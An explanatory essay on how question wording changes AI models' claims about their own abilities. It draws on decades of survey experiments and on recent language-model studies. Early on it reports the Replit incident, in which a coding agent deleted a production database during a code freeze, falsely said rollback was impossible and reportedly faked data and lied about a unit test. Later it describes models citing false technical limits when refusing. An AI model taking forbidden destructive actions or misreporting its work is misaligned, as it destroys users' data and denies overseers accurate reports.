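# How question wording changes what AI models say they can do

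## What a capability claim is and how it can be wrong

AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce claims about their own abilities, such as "I can translate this contract" or "I can't open web pages." These claims can change with the wording of the question even when the model and the task stay the same. Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers also change with wording. Unlike a statement of opinion, a claim about ability can be checked by having the model attempt the task and comparing the result with the claim.

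One such check happened by accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands. According to Fortune, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his July 19 post, in which he recalled that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, and added that "the rollback did work".

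Nobody has established why the agent got this wrong. Lemkin suspected that it had either made the answer up or lacked information about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave an explanation close to the second, telling TechTarget that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The press accounts quote the agent's answer but not the question that prompted it, so an outsider cannot tell whether a different question would have led to a better answer.

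### How a model learns to talk about itself

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A prompt is the text that the model receives and continues. In a chat product, the prompt includes the user's question and usually a system prompt, which the deployer (the company running the product) places before the conversation to set the model's role, tools and rules. An airline's system prompt might state that the model is a booking assistant, can search flights and must not give refunds. The customer normally doesn't see the system prompt.

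Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where a model's sentences about itself come from, using two families of small models whose developers have published intermediate versions. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous, mostly unselected collection of books, code and web pages. The resulting model continues text but has no settled habit of answering, and may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected dialogues in which an assistant answers well, then adjust it towards the kind of answer that human raters prefer. For OLMo 2, the newer of the two families, the dialogues came to about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining.

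That small addition supplies most of the self-description. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens on which the older family was pretrained, but it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the OLMo 2 dialogues. Šekrst also counted two phrases that bear more directly on ability. "I don't have time" is three to four times as common as "I don't have access" in the pretraining texts, while "I don't have access" is about seven to nine times as common as "I don't have time" in the post-training texts.

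The habit is also tied to the chat format. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the finished assistant referred to itself as an AI in 5.2 percent of answers, down from 33.8 percent. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), which tested whether models recognise their own writing under different assigned personas, supports a compatible view that a model's self, so far as it has one, is the Assistant character that post-training mainly shapes. But Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the questions concerned consciousness, so the counts are better evidence of where the phrasing comes from than of how a large commercial assistant will describe its abilities.

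Disclaimers can also enter training more deliberately. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for producing practice dialogues for agents. A strong model writes the whole conversation, including the system prompt, the user's requests and the simulated tool output, and its instructions encourage it to include refusals of requests beyond the assistant's capabilities. Other models then train on these dialogues. The refusals reflect the scripted assistant's limits, and the method doesn't check whether the trained model shares them.

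A capability claim that a model learned in training can still be true. If a product has no web access and its developer trained it to say so, the claim is correct. The claim becomes false when the developer adds a browser, though the model may keep repeating it.

### Four outcomes

Capability here means what a model can do when it makes a proper attempt under stated conditions, including which tools it has. A capability claim is a model's statement that it can do or has done something, and a capability disclaimer is its statement that it cannot. Either statement can be right or wrong, so comparing it with an attempt gives four possible outcomes.

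| | The attempt succeeds | The attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model states that it can | True claim: a chatbot offers to translate a French recipe and translates it correctly | Overclaim: a chatbot promises to send a reminder at noon tomorrow but has no means of sending one |
| The model states that it cannot | Underclaim: a chatbot states that it cannot write a limerick in Welsh, then writes a sound one when the user insists | True disclaimer: a chatbot without live data states that it cannot check whether the 8:15 train is late |

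The Replit agent's statement about the rollback was an underclaim, though it concerned the platform's functions more than the model's own skill. By Lemkin's account, the same agent had also overclaimed. The Register reports that shortly before the deletion, he complained that it was hiding bugs behind fake data and "lying about our unit test" (a unit test is a small automatic check that a piece of code works). A false report of completed work is an overclaim, so a model that underclaims in one situation is not necessarily cautious in general.

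The comparison is harder than the table makes it look. One success refutes a flat "I cannot" unless it was luck. One failure is much weaker evidence against "I can", because the model might have succeeded with a clearer instruction, more time or a second try. Results also vary between runs of the same prompt. If a model solves a problem in six runs out of ten, neither "yes" nor "no" describes its ability well, and whether its answer counts as correct depends on the success rate the evaluator requires.

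### What "can you?" asks

"Can you restore this database?" can mean several things. It may be a question about general skill, meaning whether the model knows how to restore databases of this kind, or about whether an attempt on this particular database, in its present state, will succeed. It may also be about tool access, meaning whether the platform has a rollback function and whether the agent or its user can operate it. Or it may be about permission, since an agent that is able to alter a database should still leave it alone during a freeze.

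A model can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the tool and, since it reported that no earlier versions survived, about the particular database too. Its general skill was barely at issue. The conditions also need to be stated before anyone can score the answer. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists separate recovery methods for development and production databases, and on the Core plan the production method reaches back seven days. The same "yes" can therefore be true or false depending on how long ago the mistake happened.

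Ability and permission are especially easy to confuse because "I cannot" can mean either. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran separate studies of how people perceive a model's denial of a request, one about technical limitations and the other about policy restrictions. The studies compared a brief baseline denial that gave no reason with styles they called factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the baseline more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

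These ratings concern how a denial comes across, and a false denial can come across well. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research took the stated reason for a denial at face value, and instead examines reasons that are demonstrably false. In one example, a model could identify an anemometer until it had a weather tool, and then replied that it could only provide weather information.

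Even careful readers have trouble telling the reasons apart. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public training datasets and sorted them under those two headings. Several of their 16 categories resemble the senses of "can" above. "Skills" covers missing ability, "Modalities" covers missing channels such as image output or an unsupported outside service, "Missing Context" covers a task that lacks necessary material, and "Chain of Command" covers a prohibition in the system prompt. Four people independently labelled 501 of the refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27 percent of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen a varied and awkward sample, which lowers agreement. They also attribute the disagreement to the refusals, many of which gave no clear reason. Some requests fall under both headings.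 For example, a text-only model that turns down a request for a graphic image lacks the ability and, very likely, the permission.

Models also sometimes appear to describe a restriction as an inability. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat Wikipedia text supplied in the prompt. GPT-4.1 in particular refused some requests by citing technical limits on handling long text. The researchers treated such explanations as language that models have learned to use when refusing, which seems the right default. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a model that readily analysed outside companies but said the function was "not available" when the subject was its own provider. The evidence is a single 86-turn conversation coded by one author, so it shows that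 the pattern can occur but not how often.

The wording of a refusal matters for scoring. "I may not discuss that" makes no claim about capability, so having the model attempt the task cannot refute it. "I am unable to discuss that" is a capability disclaimer, and it is an underclaim if the model can do the task, even when the developer wanted the model to refuse.

### Which wordings, and why they matter for evaluation

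A wording effect is a change in answers caused by changing how a question is asked but not what it asks about. Survey researchers isolate these effects with split-ballot experiments, which randomly assign people in a sample to different versions of the same question. For models, six kinds of change have received most of the relevant research or are most directly related to ability. The examples below all start from "Can you find the bug in this program?"

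| What changes | Example of a changed version |
|---|---|
| Answer format | "I can find the bug in this program. Agree or disagree?" |
| Subject of the question | "Can today's AI models find the bug in this program?" |
| Presupposition, meaning what the question takes for granted | "Given that language models cannot really understand code, can you find the bug?" |
| Request for a number | "What is the probability that you will find the bug?" |
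| Role | The system prompt describes the model as a senior software engineer |
| Stated tools or limits | The system prompt lists a tool for looking up documentation, or permits the model to stop if the task is impossible |

Šekrst's experiments suggest how large two of these effects can be, although they tested claims about consciousness, not ability. When asked "Are you conscious?", the finished OLMo 2 assistant denied it in 23 of 25 runs. When the prompt demanded a single word without hedging, denials fell to 15 and the model asserted consciousness 9 times. Across ten statements about inner life, telling the model beforehand that it had none raised the rate of denial from 58.8 to 92.0 percent. Nobody can say which of those answers were correct, but a claim about ability can be checked by having the model attempt the task, at least when the result is checkable.

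Some of the changes in the table can alter the correct answer as well as the wording. A question about "today's AI models" is strictly about a different subject than a question about "you", so a model may answer the two differently without contradicting itself. A model that really gains a search tool can do more than before, so its answers ought to change. When a role or tool is added, a changed answer counts as a wording effect only if the addition makes no difference to the task.

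*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that a model's answer reflects its own abilities. Across nine evaluations, it found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. Wording the question in the first person made the answers more favourable but no more specific to the model. The paper studied behaviour, and the results might be different for ability. If they are not, a model's "yes" is closer to a guess about what assistants can usually do than to a report on itself.

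Capability elicitation is the set of methods evaluators use to get a model to show the most it can do, such as trying different prompts, supplying suitable tools and allowing repeated attempts. Evaluators rely on the model's performance on tasks as evidence, but a model's statements about itself can influence which tasks they try and whether the model makes a serious attempt. The main question is whether a badly worded question only produces a poor forecast from the model or also causes evaluators to mismeasure what the model can do.

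## What survey research found about question wording

Survey researchers mostly tested how wording affects the opinions people report. Opinions differ from claims about ability, and this difference limited what the experiments could establish. But the same method can be used on models with little change, and several of the effects have close counterparts in the questions people ask chatbots.

### How a split-ballot experiment works

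In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked about women in politics in two ways. Interviewers asked roughly half the sample whether they agreed or disagreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". They asked the other half whether men are better suited, women are better suited, or both are equally suited. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports that 47.0 percent of the first group agreed with the statement, while 33.1 percent of the second group said men are better suited.

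To run a test like this, a researcher writes two versions of a question, randomly assigns one to each person in a single sample, and compares the answers. Random assignment is easy. Frankovic explains in *Forbid Or Allow?* that an interviewer can flip a coin, and pollsters today can use the last digit of a phone number or have a computer assign the versions.

Random assignment also lets the researcher attribute the difference in answers to the wording. People who think men are better suited to politics may be older than those who don't, or have had less schooling, or differ in ways that nobody measured. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly over the two halves, so the halves would have given nearly the same answers to the same question. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the only systematic difference that could explain it. With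 about 700 people in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five points only about one time in twenty, and the actual gap was 13.9 points.

The survey repeated the experiment in 1982 and found nearly the same gap, with 37.7 percent on the agree/disagree form and 24.4 percent on the choice form. Without random assignment, a pollster who used the agree/disagree form in 1974 and the choice form in 1982 would have reported that the belief fell by almost 23 points. Either form, used in both years, shows a fall of about nine points, and the change of form accounts for the rest.

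Researchers often check that random assignment worked. Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions*, compared the two halves of their sample on age, income, education, party and several other characteristics, and found no significant differences. But in a web experiment that Liu and Cho (2016) describe in *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales*, a programming error broke the randomisation for the first 448 cases, and the researchers threw those cases out.

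The rest of the interview also has to be the same for both halves, including the questions that come earlier. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) report that fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if the interviewer had just asked about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Over four experiments, changing the order alone moved the answers by 9 to 24 points.

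In a split-ballot experiment, each person hears only one version of a question, so the result shows that some people would have answered the other version differently, but not which ones. An experimenter can give a model both versions in separate conversations, with no memory carried over, and see which of its answers change.

### "Allow" and "forbid"

Donald Rugg published the best-known wording experiment in 1941. He asked half of his American sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing a speech seems the same as forbidding it, so the share answering "no" to the "allow" question should match the share answering "yes" to the "forbid" question.

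| Question | Would permit the speeches | Would not permit them |
|---|---|---|
| Should the United States allow them? | 25% (yes) | 75% (no) |
| Should the United States forbid them? | 46% (no) | 54% (yes) |

Changing one verb moved the result by 21 points. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

Later experiments have mostly found a gap in the same direction, but its size varies a great deal. Frankovic lists several from 1989. In New Zealand, 13 percent agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31 percent disagreed that it should forbid them. In the United States, 19 percent said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32 percent said it should not allow them. But when the General Social Survey asked about a speech by an admitted communist,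 34 percent would forbid it and 35 percent would not allow it, which is no real difference. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) cites a meta-analysis of this research that found a large average effect with wide variation around it. A new experiment with these two verbs would probably find the usual gap, but its size can't be predicted, and it might even run in the other direction.

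Hippler and Schwarz proposed the leading explanation for why people treat "forbid" and "allow" differently in 1986. They suggested that people with moderate views answer "no" to whichever question they get, because "yes, forbid it" sounds harsh and "yes, allow it" sounds like approval. On this account, the wording changes how the available answers feel to these people without changing their opinion.

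If Hippler and Schwarz's explanation were complete, the wording should hardly affect people with firm views, since firm views tend to be more extreme. Krosnick and Schuman tested this by asking people how certain they were. In December 1983 the gap was 17 points among those who were very certain about such speeches and about 19 among those who found the issue difficult. The next April they repeated the test with a question about strength of feeling. The gap was 21.7 points among people with stronger feelings and had disappeared among the rest, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. These results suggest that the explanation is incomplete, but they don't refute it, because certainty and strength of feeling are only stand-ins for how extreme a view is.

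Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, reached a similar conclusion after ten experiments on what the answers mean to people. Extreme connotations explained part of the gap. Vagueness explained another part, because answers to an "allow" question have less definite meanings than answers to a "forbid" question, so people who choose the same answer may mean different things by it. Holleman concluded that people bring similar attitudes to both questions but translate them into "yes" and "no" differently.

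The verb may also affect how people think about an issue when they have more information than the question itself. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 participants read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecuing in public places. Participants' views changed more when the issue was whether to forbid something than when it was whether to allow it. The "forbid" wording also made them less inclined to rate an argument by whether it agreed with their existing view.

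### Agreeing, choosing and "don't know"

Research like Rugg's largely stopped after the 1940s. Schuman and Presser (1977) revived it in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* and blamed the lapse partly on the old experiments being too idiosyncratic. A result about "allow" and "forbid" is little help to someone writing a question that uses neither word. They instead studied decisions every questionnaire writer has to make, such as whether to use an agree/disagree format, and reported most of their experiments in a 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*.

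In one of these experiments, researchers asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. They asked others a forced-choice question about which of the two was more to blame. Krosnick and Schuman compiled four runs of this comparison from between 1975 and 1982. Support for blaming individuals was 12 to 24 points higher with the agree/disagree form.

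Schuman and Presser also tested balance, meaning how much attention a question gives to the opposing view. They asked whether the law should make people turn down their heating at home during a serious fuel shortage, and 38.3 percent supported such a law. When the question ended with "or do you oppose such a law?", support fell to 29.4 percent, an unusually large effect for such a small addition. Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed the experiments to date in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* and found that acknowledging the other side, as in "do you favour or oppose", generally made little difference.

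Later work mostly supports this. Shaeffer and colleagues asked Americans in 2002 whether the government "is or is not doing enough" to protect citizens' rights in the war on terrorism, and compared this with a version that spelled out both positions. In the two versions, 67.4 and 66.5 percent said it was doing enough. Liu and Cho compared four degrees of balance on 16 questions and found a significant difference on only one. They suggest that balance matters less on a web page, where respondents can see both answers even if the question favors one.

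Giving people an actual argument for the other side has more effect. One question asked whether people favoured requiring a police permit to buy a gun, and another version offered the alternative view that this would intrude too far on citizens' gun rights. In five experiments on this question reported by Krosnick and Schuman, the counterargument lowered support by amounts ranging from less than one point to about eight. On compulsory union membership, a counterargument cut support by 6 to 12 points. But an argument gives people something new to think about, so it is debatable whether both groups were still asked the same question. The same doubt applies to a prompt that tells a model why it might fail before asking whether it can succeed.

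The largest of these effects came from offering people a way not to answer. In the 1974 General Social Survey, 6.8 percent of respondents volunteered that they didn't know when asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. When the question included "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?", 29.0 percent chose that option. By 1982 these figures had fallen to 3.8 and 14.4 percent. Asking a separate question first, such as "Do you have an opinion on this?", typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. Kalton and Schuman report that another team found a much smaller increase on a very familiar topic and a much larger one on an unfamiliar topic.

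Oddly, the extra "don't know" answers barely changed the balance of opinion among everyone else. In 1974, among people who gave a view of the courts, about 84 percent wanted them to be harsher when the question lacked the extra option, and 85 percent when it included it. In most of Schuman and Presser's other experiments, too, the people who switched to "don't know" seem to have been divided in much the same way as those who still gave an opinion.

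Offering a middle answer has a similar effect. In 1976, interviewers asked people whether penalties for using marijuana should be stricter or less strict. When they also offered "about the same as they are now", the share choosing it rose from 7.7 to 17.2 percent among people who felt strongly and from 14.9 to 38.1 percent among those who did not. This was the only kind of wording change in Krosnick and Schuman's 27 experiments that consistently affected people with weak opinions more. Across all their tests, people with strong or certain opinions were less affected by wording about as often as they were more affected. This is strong evidence against the assumption, held by many experienced pollsters, that wording could sway only people who didn't much care.

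### Acquiescence and its explanations

The crime experiment found what is usually called acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Psychologists had long discussed it as a possible flaw in personality and attitude tests. Kalton and Schuman write that by 1982 the dominant view was that it hardly mattered in those tests, although Campbell and colleagues had found evidence in 1960 that it might matter in surveys of the public.

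The clearest way to detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is to reverse the statement. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement "Individuals are more to blame than social conditions" and another group the same statement with the two causes swapped. In the first group, 59.6 percent agreed. If wording made no difference, the same share of the second group should have disagreed, but only 43.2 percent did, so majorities of the two groups agreed with opposite statements. If a single group had answered this way, at least 16 percent of its members would have agreed with both.

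Psychologist Jon Krosnick, whose experiments with Schuman are described above, has estimated that acquiescence averages about 10 percent. The crime and politics questions therefore showed more acquiescence than average.

People with less schooling seem to show it most. Schuman and Scott's results on women in politics, divided by years of education, give the percentage who thought men better suited:

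| Years of schooling | 1974: agreed | 1974: chose | Gap | 1982: agreed | 1982: chose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 56.6 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 54.5 | 32.7 | 21.8 |
| 12 | 44.5 | 37.5 | 7.0 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 14.5 |
| 13 or more | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.6 | 24.3 | 19.9 | 4.4 |

The gap is more than 20 points in the least educated group in both years. The link with education was borderline significant in 1974 and significant in 1982, but telephone surveys that repeated the first experiment found a weaker link than in either year. The link is probably real, but it does not appear consistently.

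One explanation for acquiescence is deference. Respondents may agree with a statement an interviewer reads out because they are being polite or because the interviewer seems to know more. This would account for the education pattern if less educated people feel a greater difference in status. It also fits a result from Kamoen and colleagues, who found no general tendency to agree in twelve experiments where Dutch readers rated texts on paper forms or similar, without an interviewer. For five of 13 pairs of adjectives, people were more likely to disagree with the negative version than to agree with the positive one. For example, they rated a text as more personal when asked whether it was impersonal than when asked whether it was personal. But these experiments also differed from the crime survey in topic and vocabulary, so the absence of an interviewer may not explain the result.

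Another explanation for acquiescence is low effort. Judging a statement properly means looking for reasons against it as well as for it, and someone who is tired or in a hurry may look for supporting reasons and stop at the first one. This also fits the education pattern, if careful weighing is harder for people with less practice at it. Better evidence is research from 1971, cited by Shaeffer and colleagues, in which acquiescence was more likely when a question came later in a questionnaire. Respondents get more tired during an interview, but the interviewer's status doesn't rise, so this favours low effort over deference. Krosnick and Schuman's results fit low effort less well. In all four of their acquiescence tests, the effect was slightly larger among people who felt strongly about the issue, who might be expected to take more care, though the difference was never significant.

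Some of the apparent acquiescence may be a real shift in meaning. The forced-choice question on women in politics offered "equally suited" as an answer, and the agree/disagree version didn't. People who had never considered that answer might have chosen it once they heard it, which would produce a gap even if no one was inclined to agree with whatever statement they were given. The reversed crime statements are harder to explain this way. Someone who blames individuals and social conditions equally should reject both statements, since each is true only if one is *more* to blame. Such people would lower agreement in both groups, yet more than half of each group agreed.

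Rugg's result is hard to explain if people simply like to agree. If the two halves of his sample had answered consistently, the shares answering "no" to the two questions would have added up to 100 percent. They added up to 121 percent, whereas a tendency to agree would have produced too many "yes" answers. Kamoen and colleagues found a similar excess of disagreement for some of their adjectives. People may still tend to agree, but the particular words can outweigh that tendency. On this evidence, low effort is the best-supported general explanation, and shifts in meaning account for a good part of the variation between questions. Deference remains plausible for interviews, but none of these experiments separates it from other causes.

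Fatigue and deference to an interviewer are human conditions, so a model that tends to answer "yes" may do so for other reasons. The experimental designs don't depend on the cause, however, and researchers have since used reversed statements to look for the same tendency in language models.

### Consistency and correctness

None of these experiments established which version of a question was better. The two halves of Rugg's sample gave 75 and 54 percent, and no record could show what share of Americans actually opposed the speeches. Kalton and Schuman regard this as the central limitation of research on opinion questions. With no true answer to compare against, researchers could test whether two forms gave consistent results but could rarely say which was correct. They could only treat a large gap as a warning and a small one as some reassurance.

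Researchers could get around this indirectly. If a question measures an attitude well, the answers should be related to other things that theory connects with that attitude. Shaeffer and colleagues compared their two versions of the question about rights by checking how well each predicted answers to related questions on terrorism, and found little difference. This approach depends on the theory being right. Kalton and Schuman point out that when the expected relationship fails to appear, the problem may just as easily be the theory as the question.

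Wording also affects answers to questions of fact, where each person has a true value that someone could in principle look up. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment that asked about family income through a series of yes/no questions. When the series started at "more than $5,000" and worked upwards until the person said "no", 37.5 percent reported $15,000 or more. When it started at $25,000 and worked downwards until the person said "yes", 63.7 percent did. Families in the two groups presumably earned about the same, so at least one of these figures was badly wrong. In both series, the answer that ended the questions left the person near the starting figure.

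Records can sometimes show which survey method is more accurate. In a 1976 study, researchers asked people about drunken-driving charges that could be checked against records. For some people, a random device picked the question, so the interviewer couldn't know which one they were answering. Of this group, 35 percent failed to report the charge, compared with an average of 48 percent for the other methods. An experiment on opinions would have shown only that the methods gave different results, because there are no records to check opinions against.

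Even for facts, studies like this were uncommon. Most checks against records tested only one way of asking. Many comparisons of wording had no records, so they relied on an assumption about which way people err. If people tend to forget illnesses, for example, the wording that produces more reports of illness is taken to be better. In one small study of media use, a group that had promised to answer carefully, and received instructions and feedback, reported reading 2.9 books in the past three months, while a group given an ordinary interview reported 5.3. The researchers considered the lower figure more accurate because people tend to exaggerate their reading, but they didn't check how many books anyone had read.

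A claim about ability can be treated as an answer to a question of fact, because it can be checked against an attempt at the task, as other factual answers are checked against records. This works only if the question is specific enough. Kalton and Schuman note that answers often correlate poorly with the facts when a question mixes fact with judgement, such as "Would you say your health now is excellent, good, fair or poor?" "Are you good at debugging?" is a question of this type. Two people, or two versions of a model, could perform identically but answer differently because they apply different standards for "good". "Can you find the bug in this program?" leaves much less room for such differences.

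### When people describe themselves

Relatively few wording experiments have asked people what they can do or what they know. The closest comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, which in 1994 asked 595 randomly selected participants about limits on everyday functioning. *Asking neutral versus leading questions* compares two wordings. People reported more limitations when asked "How much difficulty do you have" with an activity, which assumes some difficulty, than when asked the neutral "Do you have any difficulty."

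However, the two versions had similar reliability and validity, and gave similar results in a model predicting who would become disabled. The presupposition seems to have raised the number of limitations people reported without making their answers less informative about who was at risk. The researchers suggest that the leading form may be the best choice, since it also captures how severe a difficulty is and takes less interview time.

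Wording has made less difference to other self-descriptions. In a 1979 experiment that Shaeffer and colleagues summarise, 73 percent of people thought they got enough exercise when the alternative was "or not", and 72 percent when it was "or too little physical exercise". Similarly, 33 percent said they were overweight when asked a plain yes-or-no question, and 34 percent when choosing from a list that also included "underweight" and "about right". People may have already decided whether they are overweight before anyone asks. The one significant result in Liu and Cho's experiments also involved a self-description. When the question spelled out both possibilities, 17 percent admitted that they did not regularly follow the news, compared with 12 or 13 percent for the other versions.

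Wording had a much larger effect on whether people would admit to not knowing something. Schuman and Presser asked for opinions on two proposed laws so obscure that few respondents, if any, could have heard of them. About 30 percent gave an opinion anyway, which for most of them implied knowledge they did not have. When the question explicitly offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share giving an opinion fell by about two-thirds, to 10 percent or less. Another team got similar results with an issue it had made up.

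## Yes/no questions, agree/disagree questions and reversed statements

"Can you find the bug in this program?" is a yes/no question, and people often answer yes/no questions differently from questions that name two options. Asking "can you?" should produce more overclaims if models share the human tendency to agree, and more underclaims if they lean towards "no". Researchers have looked for both tendencies, but they used opinion polls, legal texts and personality questionnaires, so their results are only indirect evidence of how models answer questions about ability.

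### Poll questions put to older models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test. They took questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel survey and wrote a second version of each that should trigger a known human response effect. For acquiescence, they used 176 questions with two options. One asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that", suggested "more united", and offered only "yes" and "no". Each model answered each version 50 times, and the researchers measured how much the share of responses choosing the suggested answer changed between versions.

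The nine models, now several generations old, were six versions of Llama 2 (three sizes, each with and without chat training), Solar, which is built on Llama 2, and two versions of GPT-3.5. On the acquiescence questions alone, their results look fairly similar to human results. Six of the nine moved significantly towards the suggested answer, by between 2 and 19 points. One moved 12 points away from it, and two showed no significant change.

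The researchers still concluded that models do not generally behave like human respondents, partly because typos often changed the models' answers but barely affect people's. Misspelling or scrambling words in the acquiescence questions moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 12 to 29 points, whereas the leading question had moved them by less than 6. In the "allow" and "forbid" experiment, the answers of the three Llama 2 models without chat training moved 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction from people's. However, some of the question pairs in that experiment differed in more than the verb. For example, one question asked whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and its partner asked whether voting is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid.

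Typos in the same questions had no significant effect on three of the six models that followed the suggestion, so those three may well have really been sensitive to leading questions. But the nine models shared no pattern, and none matched people on all five effects tested.

### Five wordings of one legal question

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected to the wording "wouldn't you agree", a negative question to which a "yes" can be ambiguous. Braun also used questions with correct answers, so the experiment is a closer parallel to claims about ability than a poll is.

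The questions came from nine legal text classification tasks, of which seven were in English, one in German and one in Polish. In one English task, the model had to decide whether a sentence defines a term. Braun phrased every question in five ways and told the model to reply with a single word.

| Wording | Example | Answer that means "definition" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What type of sentence is this? | "Definition" (the alternative is "Other") |
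| Yes/no | Is the sentence defining a term? | "Yes" |
| Agreement | Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term? | "Yes" |
| Negated agreement | Don't you agree that the sentence is defining a term? | Probably "yes" |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term? | "No" |

Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o each answered almost 38,000 of these question variations. If the models tended to say yes or agree, as people do, the yes/no and agreement wordings should have produced more answers equivalent to the first option, which is "definition" in this example.

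In English, by contrast, moving from the neutral wording to the yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31 percent (Llama-3.3-70B) to 203 percent (Mistral). "Do you agree" raised it by 29 to 187 percent, and "don't you agree" by 21 to 148 percent. Some of these percentages are large because the starting number was small. For example, Llama-3.1-8B chose the second option for 14 percent of the English texts under the neutral wording and answered "no" for 41 percent under the yes/no wording.

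German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. In German, the yes/no wording raised second-option answers by 220 percent in Mistral and lowered them by 24 percent in GPT-4o.

### Do models favour the word "no"?

Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The main evidence is that four of the five models answered "no" under the disagreement wording more often than they chose the second option under the neutral wording.

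However, a model that answers "no" to "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" is choosing "definition", the first option. Its "no" answers should therefore be compared with how often it chose the first option under the neutral wording. This table uses Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions, and a consistent respondent would have the same number in every column.

| Model | First option, neutral | "Yes", yes/no wording | "No", disagreement wording | Change from neutral to disagreement |
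|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 1,390 | −52% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 734 | −73% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 1,605 | −46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 269 | −85% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,476 | −31% |

In all five models, the numbers in the "no" column are lower than those in the neutral column. They would be higher if the models favored the word "no". The models endorsed the first option less often in each type of reworded question, whether rejecting it meant saying "no" or "yes". They seem to avoid endorsing the option named in the question.

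The agreement and disagreement wordings can also be compared directly. A consistent model would answer "no" to one and "yes" to the other for each text, giving 3,394 "no" answers in total. Four of the models gave between 2,374 and 2,712, so they must have said "yes" to both wordings for at least 20 to 30 percent of the texts, depending on the model. That is closer to human acquiescence than to a preference for "no". GPT-4o gave 3,453 "no" answers, close to the consistent total. But some of the double "yes" answers may come from models misreading "do you disagree", which is an awkward question.

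These comparisons depend on the labels in Braun's main table, and the paper is inconsistent about them. The text describes the disagreement answers as inverted for scoring, but the appendix's totals for these answers equal the main table's plain "yes" counts. GPT-4o's results suggest that the main table is right. In the appendix, its accuracy across the seven English tasks is 5 to 43 percent on the disagreement wording and 66 to 95 percent on the yes/no wording. A capable model would score that far below chance if its answers had not been inverted. If the main table's labels are wrong, "no" answers still become less common in four of the five models, but more common in Llama-3.3-70B.

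The reluctance to endorse the first option may come largely from the neutral wording. Only 1,679 of the English texts belong under the first option, and every model chose it more often than that. Much of the excess comes from one task, in which the models had to say what a clause specifies about liability by choosing "Cap" or "Uncapped". Half of its 1,246 texts had no cap on liability, and a clause about some other subject fits neither label. Four of the models answered "Cap" almost every time. When the question was instead whether the clause specifies a cap, "no" fit all the other clauses, and the models used that answer.

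When the liability task is excluded, the yes/no wording lowers first-option answers by 6 to 26 percent in three models and raises them by 12 and 15 percent in Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. The result for the disagreement wording is more robust to this exclusion. "No" answers still fall by 37 to 87 percent in four models, though they rise by 26 percent in GPT-4o. Braun's data therefore provide little evidence that models generally favor "no", and the tendency to avoid endorsing a named option is weaker and less uniform than it appears in the totals. The data also show that two seemingly equivalent questions can offer answers with different meanings, as in some of the human experiments.

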